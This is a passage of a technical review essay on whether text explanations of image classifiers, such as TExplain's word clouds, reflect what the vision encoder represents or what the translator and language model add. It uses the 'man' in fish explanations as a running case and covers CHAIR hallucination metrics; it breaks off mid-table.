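# Telling what a vision encoder represents from what a language model adds in text explanations of image models

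## Where a word in a text explanation of an image model can come from

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "steam locomotive". Most of the network is a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors of numbers called features. A small final layer turns the features into a category. People cannot read features directly, so several interpretability methods pass them to a language model, which describes them in ordinary words. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example.

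A language model writes plausible sentences whether or not its input is informative. Suppose the description of a fish picture contains the word "man". The encoder may have learned to associate fish with the people who catch them, which would matter to anyone who relies on the classifier. Or the encoder may represent nothing about people, and the language model may have added the word only because captions about fish often mention a man. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the explained model computes, so a description can be plausible, or even true of the picture, without being faithful.

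### From picture to sentence

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical pipeline. A network called a vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. Its output just before the classification layer is 577 vectors of 768 numbers each. A much smaller network, the translator, converts these vectors into input for a language model, which then writes a sentence. TExplain samples many such sentences and shows their most frequent words as a word cloud.

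The encoder and the language model are frozen, so training changes only the translator's weights, in this case using 14 million pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, the picture passes through the encoder and the translator, the language model assigns a probability to every word of the real caption, and training adjusts the translator to raise those probabilities. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the general form, in which a language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given everything before it, including picture vectors placed ahead of the text.

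This training goal favours any translator that makes the real captions probable, whether or not it reflects the inner workings of the encoder. One response is to make the translator as simple as possible. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected several encoders to a language model with 6 billion parameters through a single linear layer, which can only form weighted sums of the encoder's features. This leaves the translator less room to add associations of its own, but it can still map a fish feature partly in the direction of "man".

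### Four routes for one word

The least problematic source of a word is the picture itself. In the earlier fish example, this would mean that a man is holding the fish, the encoder's features represent this, and the language model describes it.

If the picture contains no man, the word is a hallucination, meaning text that mentions something absent from the image. It may still come from the encoder. An encoder that met fish and men together throughout its training images may have formed fish features that carry something of "man" with them. How likely this is depends on the training images. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked every face in the ImageNet challenge set, a standard collection for training classifiers. Only 3 of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, yet 17% of its 1.43 million images contain at least one face. The rate runs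 from 97.5% for "bridegroom" down to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a saltwater fish. An encoder trained on this set had almost no chance to pair rock beauties with faces, so a "man" in the explanation of a rock beauty would probably have some other origin. (A face count misses hands and turned backs, so it understates how often people appear.)

The word can also come from the translator. Its training captions pair fish with men too, so it can learn to turn features that represent only fish into an input that makes the language model more likely to write "man". The association is then in the translator's weights, and neither frozen network has to contain it.

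Finally, a word can come from the language model itself. Once the model has written "fish", it may continue with "man" because the two words often go together in text. Merullo and colleagues call this "LM runoff". In their example, the language model correctly produces "the beach" and then adds "building a sandcastle", although the encoder gave it no information about a sandcastle. They judged the problem to be small in their results but granted that nobody can know its full extent. *MASS* (2025) describes the same weakness in captioning models generally, where a word that often followed a given opening in training can score high whether or not it matches the image.

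Several of these routes can operate at once, and the printed word looks the same in every case.

### The odds of a word

A short piece of probability separates part of this. Write z for the features, c for the text so far, and w for the event that "man" turns up in the rest of the sentence. The odds of w are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Then:

odds(w | z, c) = [ p(z | w, c) / p(z | not w, c) ] × odds(w | c)

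This follows from applying Bayes' rule to w and to "not w" and dividing the first result by the second, which cancels the shared term p(z | c). The last factor is the text prior, expressed as the odds of the word given only the other words. The bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical these features are of sentences that mention a man than of sentences that do not. *Residual Decoding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea when it defines the language prior as the text-only distribution and divides it out of the prediction made with the image.

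Suppose 100 of 1,000 captions mention a fish, and 60 of those 100 also mention a man. Once the sentence contains "fish", the prior odds of "man" are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

| Features (all values invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "man" | Probability of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry nothing about people | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Typical of fish pictures with a man | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| Typical of fish pictures without one | 0.25 | 0.375 | 27% |

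If the features are uninformative, the ratio is 1 and the text prior does not change. "Man" then appears in six out of ten sentences without any contribution from the encoder.

The ratio for "man" can be above 1 even if the encoder does not represent men. Suppose 180 of the other 900 captions also mention a man, so that 240 captions do and 760 do not. Before the sentence has mentioned any fish, the odds of "man" are 240 to 760, or about 0.32. Suppose also that the features encode fish perfectly and people not at all. Fish occur in 25% of the captions with a man and in about 5.3% of the captions without one, so features that indicate a fish have a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raise the odds of "man" to 1.5. They are evidence for "man" only because captions that mention fish are more likely to mention a man. Once the word "fish" is in the text, the same features have a ratio of 1. The split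 between image evidence and text prior therefore depends on where in the sentence one measures it, and a test for "man" has to hold the fish constant.

The identity is exact for a true joint distribution of words and features, which a trained network only approximates. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested how close the approximation is in four vision-language models, which join a vision encoder to a language model to answer questions about images. They gave each model an image and a text passage that supported different answers. They measured its preference with the image alone, with the passage alone and with neither, and used these measurements to predict its preference with both. Taking logarithms turns the identity into a sum, and Bayes' rule gives each term a weight of 1 if the image and passage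 are independent given the answer. Freely fitted weights for the image and passage predicted the preferences much better. For Qwen3.5-4B, they explained 80% of the variance, compared with 48% for weights of 1, though some of that gap may come from the independence assumption. The weight on the prior is more informative. It was close to 1 for three models but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B, so subtracting the text prior at full strength would overcorrect that model.

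Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, also conclude that a trained captioner, BLIP, favours common texts too much, but their evidence is weaker. They asked BLIP to match 1,000 images from its training data to their captions. Dividing each score by the text prior raised accuracy from 37.1% to 71.7%. They interpret this as a sign of bias, but each caption in the pool belonged to one image, however common its wording, so the division would help even a perfect model.

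### Good captions, misleading explanations

A captioner should use its prior. If a photograph is too blurred to show who is holding a fish, and most photographs of someone holding a fish show a man, then "man" is the best guess, and training favours a captioner that makes it. As the visual evidence weakens, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the answer depends more on the prior.

Vision-language models do roughly this. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven of them on images that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Image clarity and prior strength both affected the answers of ten models, and the two effects added up in log-odds, as the identity would suggest. When the researchers applied blur at the model's own input size, the strongest blur cut the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48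 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. However, the two effects together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, so they show which way answers tend to shift but cannot predict a single answer.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a similar pattern with recoloured objects. They asked models about the colour of a purple banana, calling it either "the banana" or "the object", and gradually removed the colour from the photograph. In five of six models, naming the banana affected the answer more as the colour faded. They also tried to predict the size of this effect from each model's own prior and likelihood, but the predictions failed a calibration check. This is another reason to treat the identity as a guide rather than a description of the network.

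The same habit becomes harmful when someone reads the caption as an explanation of the encoder. The less information the features carry, the more the text reflects the caption collection, but it stays just as fluent. A poor encoder can therefore get a rich description full of typical details. An engineer who finds "man" in that description may start removing images of fishermen from the training data to correct an association the encoder never had.

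### In the picture, in the features, in the decision

Papers in this literature tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the image contains a man, that the encoder represents a man, and that the classifier uses him when it labels the image "fish".

Human annotators can tell by looking whether an image contains a man. Their agreement with an explanation shows that the explanation is true of the image, but not that the word "man" came through the features.

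For the claim about the encoder, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the features to test whether they carry a given piece of information. If a probe can tell fish pictures with a man from fish pictures without one, using the features alone, then the information is there, and no language model took part in finding it. A probe needs controls, because it can succeed through some correlated property. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a neat example. Its probes read the image vectors inside a vision-language model and predicted which object a text query referred to. Accuracy rose well above the 50% chance level in the middle and late layers, and stayed at chance when the prompt contained no such query. (Barua and colleagues use "probe" for a measurement of a model's answers. Here it always means the trained classifier.)

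A model's features can contain information that doesn't affect the category it predicts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) includes a picture that a classifier labels "cat". An earlier method, which describes the features of the whole image, explains the label with the word "cushions". The paper's own method first isolates the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, and returns "whisker spots". This is closer to a claim about what the classifier used, but the method chooses from a list of phrases that language models wrote after being given the predicted category, so its explanation can still reflect what those models associate with the category.

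Direct evidence that a model uses some information comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and seeing how its output changes. Here one would remove the information about men from the features and check whether the score for "fish" changes. Since any damage can change an answer, the comparison must include removals of the same size elsewhere. Vankadaru and DuTell, for instance, disabled 20 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the network. On seven of eight architectures this reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, while disabling randomly chosen heads reversed at most 6.5%. Retraining tests whether a network can do without the information. When Yang and colleagues blurred every face in ImageNet and trained new networks on the blurred images, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A classifier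 can therefore do without faces, but one trained on the original images may still rely on them.

A baseline measures how well a system scores without the part of interest, which for a text-only baseline is the image. On one benchmark, Lin and colleagues replaced each photograph with pure noise, and BLIP still picked the right caption out of five 99.1% of the time, because the wrong captions were scrambled sentences. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), a study of how vision-language models estimate real-world sizes from a single image, reports that on one of its two test sets, no open model given the image beat a language model without it.

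Researchers measure the text prior in much the same way, by withholding the image, replacing it with a blank or noisy one, or averaging over many images. None of these is quite neutral, since a network may react to noise in ways unrelated to language. For explanations of an encoder, a text-only run shows what the language model adds by itself but misses associations stored in the translator. If the translator pairs fish with "man", that pairing has no effect until fish features arrive, and "man" then looks like evidence from the image.

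## TExplain and the word "man" in explanations of fish images

The fish example in the previous section has a real counterpart. When Taghanaki and colleagues applied TExplain to an ImageNet classifier, "man" was prominent among the words TExplain produced for fish. They interpreted the word as a clue about the photographs. Their experiments rule out some other origins for some words, but don't establish where "man" came from.

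### From features to a word cloud

The classifier is ViT-base, a vision transformer. The translator has three layers with no nonlinear step between them, so together they form a single linear map. The language model is BERT-base, used here as a decoder to write text. TExplain trains the translator for 20 passes through four caption collections, three of them gathered from the web, and then tunes it for 5 passes on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions by human annotators. This last stage probably strongly influences which words the system tends to produce.

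For each picture, the language model writes 1,000 sentences by nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to 95%. TExplain then discards the rarer words and prints the rest in sizes that reflect their frequency. To describe a whole category, it pools the sentences for all the category's pictures.

Every sentence has to be 20 to 30 words long, which may encourage hallucination. If the features convey little beyond "fish", the language model must still write at least 20 words, and people, boats and water are obvious things to add.

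### "Man" in the fish cloud

The pictures came from ImageNet-9, a dataset that *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced to study how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet classes into nine broad categories. The fish category combines 16 classes, including tench, goldfish and lionfish. In TExplain's word cloud for this category, "water" was larger than "fish", and "man" was also prominent.

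Taghanaki and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from "water": that the classifier is more likely to rely on shortcuts, cues that accompany an object without being part of it, than on the object itself. Measurements by Xiao and colleagues count against this. They gave five ImageNet-trained networks pictures that contained only background, and the networks chose the right category 12 to 21% of the time, when guessing would give 11%. Replacing a background from the same category with one from a random category lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. Backgrounds therefore matter to such networks, but much less than objects do. (These figures cover all nine categories, and the networks did not include TExplain's.)

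The authors were more cautious in their conclusion about "man", suggesting that the dataset may contain many photographs of fishermen displaying their catch. This is a claim about the pictures, and it can be true even if the classifier's features represent nothing about fishermen. At the end of the paper, the authors encourage users to run more checks so that the language model's biases do not contribute to the explanation.

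### What counting words can and cannot remove

TExplain's main defence against hallucination is to focus on frequent words. Taghanaki and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem because those words appear in most of the sentences for a given set of features. This works for accidental errors, because if the language model makes a different mistake each time, no single mistake recurs often enough to enter the word cloud.

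A text prior is systematic, because it affects every sentence in the same way. Suppose the features carry no information about people, but each sentence still has a 25% chance of mentioning a man. About 250 of the 1,000 sentences will contain the word. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 14, so the count will usually fall between 223 and 277. Sampling more sentences only gives a more precise estimate of the prior.

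| Word (all values invented) | Chance per sentence | Expected count in 1,000 | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella", an accidental error | 0.2% | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| "man", from the text prior alone | 25% | 250 | 223 to 277 |
| "man", if the features double its odds | 40% | 400 | 369 to 431 |

If the features double the odds of "man", the expected count rises to 400. Only the increase from 250 to 400 is evidence from the features, and readers can't see that increase unless they know the baseline. A different caption collection with a prior of 40% would also produce 400, even if the features were uninformative. A stricter rule that keeps only words found in most sentences would not solve this, because 60% of the captions that mentioned a fish in the previous section's example also mentioned a man, so "man" would pass. Nucleus sampling does not help either, since it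 removes unlikely words and so slightly raises the share of likely ones.

Pooling the sentences of a whole category hides how often a word appears for each picture. Suppose the 16 fish classes are equally large, four always show a man, and the other twelve never do. A perfect system, which mentions a man exactly when one is present, would use "man" in 25% of all sentences. A 25% prior with uninformative features would produce the same share. But for any single picture, the perfect system would use "man" in either all 1,000 sentences or none, while the prior would produce it in about 250. A category cloud merges these counts, so it cannot distinguish a perfect explanation from one that ignores the features.

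### Background-only pictures, human raters and Stable Diffusion

TExplain reports three tests of whether its words are faithful. One used the background-only pictures from ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues made these by cutting out the box around the object and filling the hole with copies of a strip of background from the same picture, leaving the rest unchanged. They avoided using a neural network to fill the hole because it might have learned that a gap in a flower should contain an insect, which would be the same confound as a text prior, but in the pixels.

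Taghanaki and colleagues chose pictures that kept their label after the object was removed. For a steam locomotive, TExplain's frequent words included "smoke", "train" and "track". If the cut removed the whole locomotive, "train" in the background-only word cloud cannot describe a visible one. But the classifier still labeled the picture "steam locomotive", so its features may have carried evidence of a train. The language model may also have added "train" because "track" was in the text. Pictures whose label changed would have been a useful comparison. If "train" remained frequent for those, the translator or the language model would be the more likely source. The test works even less well for fish, because the box surrounds only the fish. A man holding it can remain partly visible, and the strip that fills the hole can contain pieces of him.

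In another test, human raters saw a picture with its ten most frequent words and counted how many matched it. They also judged whether the most frequent word was relevant to the classifier's top prediction. The authors report that raters consistently found matching words and often judged the top word relevant. As with any human check, a match shows only that the word is true of the picture. A system that wrote "water", "boat" and "man" for every fish picture would also score well whenever those things were present. A fairer baseline would show raters the words for a different picture of the same category.

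The relevance ratings are more informative about the main object than about "man". The translated features are the language model's only information about the picture, so it can consistently name the right object only if they identify it. But it could add "man" based on the fish alone.

The remaining test replaced the classifier with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that produces a compressed code, called a latent, and decodes it into a picture. The researchers generated pictures from COCO captions for categories such as "kitchen". They applied TExplain to the latents and BLIP, the captioner from the previous section, to the finished pictures. Across 26 categories, the two methods' texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.845, where 1 would mean that their numerical summaries point in the same direction.

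This agreement is hard to interpret. BLIP also learned from captions, so both systems may tend to mention a sink whenever they describe a kitchen, which would raise the score. The paper gives no score for mismatched texts, such as TExplain's words for kitchens and BLIP's captions for bathrooms, so it is unclear how far 0.845 lies above the minimum one should expect. Stable Diffusion's latents also have to contain enough information to rebuild the picture, whereas a classifier can discard whatever does not help it choose a category. Tests on those latents therefore cannot show what TExplain writes when a classifier has discarded information about the man, which is the important question.

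### Apples beside cats

The current version of the paper also mentions an experiment with altered pictures of cats and dogs but leaves it out; it appears in the first version, *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added red apples to every cat picture in the training set and left the dog pictures unchanged. They trained an encoder on these pictures, then tested it on new ones with apples beside both cats and dogs. TExplain listed "apple" for the cats but not for the dogs.

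This is the best evidence in either version that TExplain can put into words an association that the encoder has learned. The apples cannot explain the difference, since both sets of test pictures contained them. The text prior is also an unlikely explanation, because captions rarely mention cats and apples together.

The result for dogs is surprising, because an encoder that has learned to treat apples as a sign of a cat should also respond to an apple beside a dog. TExplain argues that the encoder should ignore the apple because it never saw one beside a dog during training. Perhaps the encoder represents apples only in combination with cats. Or perhaps it does represent the apple beside the dog, but the translator or language model leaves it out once the sentence is about a dog. A probe for apples, trained on the encoder's features, could distinguish these explanations.

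The word "bed" appeared for both cats and dogs, which TExplain attributes to pets resting on beds in the pictures. The beds were not added to the pictures deliberately, and captions often mention beds with cats and dogs, so "bed", like "man", could come from either the vision encoder or the language model. "Apple" is easier to trace to the vision encoder because the language model is unlikely to add it on its own.

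### Repairing a bird classifier

Waterbirds is a benchmark for spurious correlations. Most of its training pictures show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, while its test pictures mix birds and backgrounds. Taghanaki and colleagues found that "water" outweighed "bird" in the word cloud for training pictures of waterbirds. In the test set the two words were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" appeared. This is good evidence that "water" depends on the features, because a fixed tendency to mention water after "bird" would affect both sets equally and so cannot explain the change.

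The researchers then used the words to repair a classifier. They selected the training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird" and located the region corresponding to that word with Grad-CAM, a method that makes heat maps from a network's gradients. They masked that region and trained the classifier further on only the masked pictures. The table shows the accuracy over three runs and the spread between them. MaskTune, an earlier method, also masks parts of pictures but does not use words to choose them.

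| Method | "Worst group" accuracy | Average accuracy | Pictures masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.79 ± 8.13% | 96.34 ± 2.12% | none |
| Random masking | 91.72 ± 2.49% | 96.59 ± 0.91% | 100% |
| MaskTune | 95.20 ± 5.33% | 97.10 ± 0.71% | 100% |
| TExplain | 95.63 ± 2.55% | 97.39 ± 0.16% | 26% |

TExplain's gain over ordinary training is 5.8 points, which is less than the spread in ordinary training's results. Its lead over MaskTune is 0.4 points, so the words added little accuracy, although they reduced the number of pictures to mask. The "worst group" does not have the lowest score in every row. Another group scored 89.49% after ordinary training and 94.06% after the repair.

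In the first version of the paper, the corresponding figures were 78.0% for ordinary training, 82.3% for random masking and 88.2% for TExplain. That comparison is fairer because random masking covered the same share of pictures as TExplain. Accuracy improved in each of the three runs, by 5 to 16 points. However, the baseline rose by almost 12 points between the two versions, twice the gain the later version reports.

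Even a large and stable gain would be little evidence of where the words came from. The procedure needs to find pictures with a conspicuous background, and an ordinary captioner could do that without access to the classifier's features. If masking the water improves accuracy on waterbirds over land, this suggests the classifier had been using the water. That evidence comes from the masking and retraining, and it would be just as strong if a person had chosen the pictures.

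### Fingers and tench, without a language model

Several studies have examined ImageNet fish classes without generating text, so neither the translator nor the language model could have affected their results. Most focus on the tench, a freshwater fish popular with anglers.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers called BagNets that score small patches of a picture separately and average the scores, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. The patches with the most evidence for "tench" often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. The photographs typically show someone holding up the fish. This is direct evidence that BagNets use fingers to identify tench, since the fingers raise the score. However, the patches are at most 33 pixels wide, so a BagNet cannot recognise a whole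 man, and a network that sees the full picture may rely on fingers less.

InceptionV1 is one such network. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) recorded which of its internal channels responded most strongly to each class and traced how those channels influenced later ones. For tench, many channels in the early layers responded to fingers, hands and people, and none responded to fish or water. Channels for fish and scales appeared only in a middle layer. For lionfish, which people rarely hold because of their venomous spines, the researchers found no channels for people. This contrast supports the claim that the encoder represents people when it processes tench, and that it learned to do so from the photographs. It is weaker evidence that the network uses these channels to identify tench, since the researchers did not disable them to see whether the answer changed.

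Another approach is to alter a picture until a classifier classifies it as a tench. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), this sometimes produced human fingers or even faces. The method changes pixels directly to raise the classifier's score, so the fingers must come from the classifier. It needs a classifier trained to resist small malicious changes, and the one in this experiment was correct on only about 58% of ImageNet pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also reports hands and faces for tench, but its pictures are less conclusive because a diffusion model helps generate them. That model has learned what usually appears beside a fish, so it may add a hand for the same reason that a language model adds "man".

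*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests whether an object that accompanies a class is enough by itself to make a classifier predict that class. Its dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains pictures of such objects without the class, for example a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Four different classifiers labeled the selected pictures as the missing class, which suggests that the association comes from the training pictures and not from a fault in one network.

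Tench is one of the 100 classes in that dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) tested the same classes in five vision-language models to find the accompanying object that most affected whether a model recognised the fish. For tench, the strongest cues were a net, a dock, reeds and a fishing rod, with effects between 5 and 22 percentage points. None of these is a person, but this study also used a language model. GPT-4 proposed the 32 candidates for each class, so the search could find only objects it already associated with tench.

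A cue can affect a classifier without being necessary. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested the suggestion from Summit that a classifier needs hands to recognise a tench. On photographs found through Google Images, the classifier recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater, so it does not need people in the picture. The lower underwater score comes from only five errors, and it may reflect murky water more than missing hands.

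An ImageNet encoder therefore very probably represents hands or people when given an image of a tench, and uses them as one cue among several. This makes the encoder a plausible source of TExplain's "man", although none of these studies examined the vision transformer that TExplain explained. But tench is only one of the 16 classes in the fish category. The encoder would be an unlikely source of "man" for rock beauties, which almost never appear with a human face in ImageNet. Separate word clouds for the 16 classes would have shown whether "man" was limited to the fish that people hold, but TExplain includes only one cloud for the whole category.

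### Describing only what drives the decision

TExplain describes everything in the features, including information the classification layer does not use. TEXTER, a method by Yamauchi and colleagues, starts instead from the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted category's score. It generates a "concept image", a synthetic picture that activates those neurons as strongly as possible.

For vision transformers, this works only with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the features as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. A vision transformer assigned the original category to 99% of the concept images with the autoencoder but only 11% without it. The other four classifiers did so for 48 to 89% of the images with the autoencoder.

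TEXTER addresses whether the classifier uses a given feature, which TExplain's word clouds do not test. Its strongest evidence is the concept image, because running the classifier on that image can show that the image contains enough to produce the label. This does not prove that the original decision depended on the same neurons, which would require an ablation.

The step from concept image to words is weaker. TEXTER compares the image with about 130 short phrases and returns the three closest. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the category name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the picture and the category. The instructions ask for the surroundings as well as the object, so a phrase about anglers could easily enter the list for tench. Almost any phrase on such a list will suit the category, so random choice is a strong baseline. For the ResNet-50 classifier, TEXTER's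 phrases scored 0.227 for similarity to the concept images, and randomly chosen phrases scored 0.205. On similarity to the original pictures, an older method that describes the whole image scored higher than TEXTER.

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on wording. They used a segmentation model to find the region of the picture that best matched each phrase, then added these regions step by step to a blank image and measured the score for the category. Regions matched to TEXTER's phrases scored higher than regions matched to random phrases for all five classifiers, but the margin for ResNet-50 was only 0.490 to 0.482. They acknowledge in their supplement that their similarity scores do not directly measure whether a phrase names the cause of the decision. For the same goldfish prediction, TEXTER returned "bright orange coloration" for a convolutional network and "glass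 aquarium" for a transformer, which they interpret as a difference in what the networks use. That may be right, but for a box turtle TEXTER also returned "burrowing behavior", which sounds more like a fact about turtles than something visible in a photograph.

TEXTER doesn't generate sentences, so it can't produce "man" just because the word "fish" came before it. But it uses a linear map from the classifier's features to those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and this map could still introduce the association. The map is trained on ImageNet photographs, in which tench and anglers appear together. If CLIP represents the angler in those photographs, the map can learn to pair fish features with phrases about fishing.

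## Comparing caption errors with an image-only model and a text-only model

TExplain has no baseline for how often its language model would write "man" about any picture of a fish. Earlier research on image captioning offers a partial solution. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared the objects that captioning models mentioned by mistake with the predictions of two simpler models, one that used only the picture and one that used only the preceding words. A mistake that the text-only model would also make probably comes from language patterns the captioning model learned, while one that the image-only model would make probably comes from an error in recognizing what is in the picture.

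### Counting absent objects

To find the wrong words, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

If 100 captions mention 200 objects, and eight of the captions contain ten absent objects between them, CHAIRi is 5% and CHAIRs is 8%.

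An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the picture or mentioned it in any of their captions. Both sources are necessary because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out many of the things they see.

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, each with a list of synonyms. In the code that Rohrbach and colleagues released, "man", "woman" and "hunter" all count as "person", so the metric does not count calling a woman a man as an error. "Fish" is not on the list, so for "a man holding a fish", CHAIR would check only for a person. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) criticise this fixed vocabulary and propose using a language model to find the objects in a caption. That covers more words but brings another language model into the measurement.

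### Image consistency and language consistency

Image consistency is the average probability that an image-only classifier assigns to objects that are mentioned in a set of captions but absent from the images. The classifier uses the same visual features as the captioners, which makes it similar to a probe. However, some of its training labels came from human captions, so the habits of caption writers can still influence its predictions.

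Language consistency uses a language model trained on COCO captions. The model receives the caption up to the wrong word and ranks its vocabulary by how likely each word is to come next. A wrong word's score is 1 divided by its rank, so the top guess scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1. For a set of captions, the released code divides 1 by the average rank. If one wrong word ranks 1st and another ranks 99th, the average rank is 50 and the score is 0.02. A few unusual words can therefore produce a low score even when most of the wrong words were predictable.

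In the paper's example, a captioner generated "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The image-only classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. For the last word of the caption, the language model predicted "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". Only the language model predicted "fork", so the error is more consistent with language than with the image.

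"Bowl" is on both lists. If the captioner had ended with "a bowl" and the picture contained none, the comparison would not have shown where the word came from. Such cases are probably common, because things that appear together in pictures also tend to appear together in captions.

The text-only model also receives some visual information indirectly, through the word "broccoli", which the captioner presumably wrote because of the picture. Its prediction estimates the text prior for "fork" given that "broccoli" is already in the sentence. That is the right comparison for the last word, but it can't be used to explain why the caption mentions broccoli.

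One score is a probability and the other is an inverse rank, so they don't measure how much of a wrong word comes from vision and how much from language. Rohrbach and colleagues mainly used them to compare captioners.

### Taking a captioner apart

The most informative comparison used a captioner called TopDown. Its image network, ResNet-101, produces a grid of features for regions of the picture. An attention mechanism weights the regions separately for each word. Two LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time, produce the caption. Rohrbach and colleagues removed these components one after another, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

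| Version of TopDown | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Plain average over regions instead of attention | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Features averaged before they reach the captioner | 25.7% | 17.8% |
| One LSTM instead of two | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| Image features supplied only at the start | 23.6% | 15.8% |

Removing attention raised CHAIRs by 3.4 percentage points, and removing the grid of features raised it by another 11.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from spatial detail rather than the attention mechanism. The small improvement in the last row surprised the researchers, who suggest that a captioner may overfit to the averaged features if it receives them at every word.

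The features came from ResNet-101 in every case, but the share of captions that mentioned an absent object more than doubled. A high hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence about what an encoder represents, since it also depends on how much of the encoder's information reaches the text generator. The same may apply to explanation methods. A translator that receives one summary vector could rely more on its text prior than one that receives a vector for every patch.

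Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, varied the encoder instead. They connected eight image encoders to the same type of text decoder, and CHAIRs ranged from 11.6% to 19.1%. Using smaller patches in a vision transformer of about the same size lowered CHAIRs from 17.9% to 14.7%, which again suggests that spatial detail matters. Training also affected the error rate. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, the best encoder's captions had a CHAIRs of 33.5%. Additional training on short captions of picture details, starting from the same encoder, reduced this to 13.9%. The captions also mentioned slightly fewer objects after this training, but that cannot explain all of the improvement, because CHAIRi fell from 24.2% to 9.0%.

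Training a captioner to match human wording more closely can also make it describe pictures less accurately. When Rohrbach and colleagues trained TopDown to maximise CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its CHAIRs rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The starting rate is 8.4% here rather than 10.8% because the captioner kept the five most likely partial sentences at each step instead of one.

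### Which errors remain

Among the five versions of TopDown, those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image-only classifier's predictions, while those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that the versions that hallucinate less are better at bringing information from the image into the sentence.

This is plausible, but both scores are averages over errors, and the set of errors changes from one version to the next. Suppose a captioner makes 80 errors from language habits and 20 from misreading pictures. If an improved version avoids 60 of the language errors, the share of visual errors rises from 20% to 50%, even though the captioner misreads pictures just as often. Image consistency can therefore rise simply because fewer language errors remain.

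The researchers found a similar change during the training of their simplest captioner. Its early errors were more consistent with the language model's errors, and its later ones with the image-only classifier's. They infer that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

Hallucinated objects tended to come late in the sentence, at the sixth word of nine on average. Earlier words may have triggered them, but English captions often put objects late anyway, and the paper gives no average position for correct objects. A more direct test prevented TopDown from naming absent objects. The captions stayed the same up to the blocked word, but the words after it differed in 47.3% of cases. In the unrestricted captions, a false "dog" could lead to a false "frisbee". Since the picture did not change, the later words must have depended on the blocked one. Blocking correct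 words as well would have been useful, because replacing any noun can change the rest of a sentence.

### Breaking up familiar pairs

On an ordinary test set, a captioner that guesses objects from co-occurrence will often be right. If most pictures of meals include a fork, adding "fork" to every meal's caption is usually accurate, and CHAIR will rarely detect the guessing. *Neural Baby Talk* (2018) introduced the Robust split, a rearrangement of COCO that makes such guesses less reliable.

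Its creators counted how often the captions mentioned each pair of the 80 object categories together. Starting with the rarest pairs, they moved pictures to the test set while keeping at least half of the examples of each category for training. This left 110,234 pictures for training and 9,138 for testing. A captioner can learn about cats and remote controls from separate training pictures, but pictures showing both appear only in the test set.

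Breaking co-occurrence in this way is an experimental control because the objects remain familiar and only their combinations are new. A captioner that recognised each object independently should do about equally well on familiar and new combinations. If a captioner makes more errors on the new ones, it probably relied on which objects usually appear together.

Rohrbach and colleagues trained and tested four captioners on both splits:

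| Captioner | CHAIRs, ordinary split | CHAIRs, Robust split |
|---|---|---|
| FC, which receives the image only at the start | 15.4% | 21.3% |
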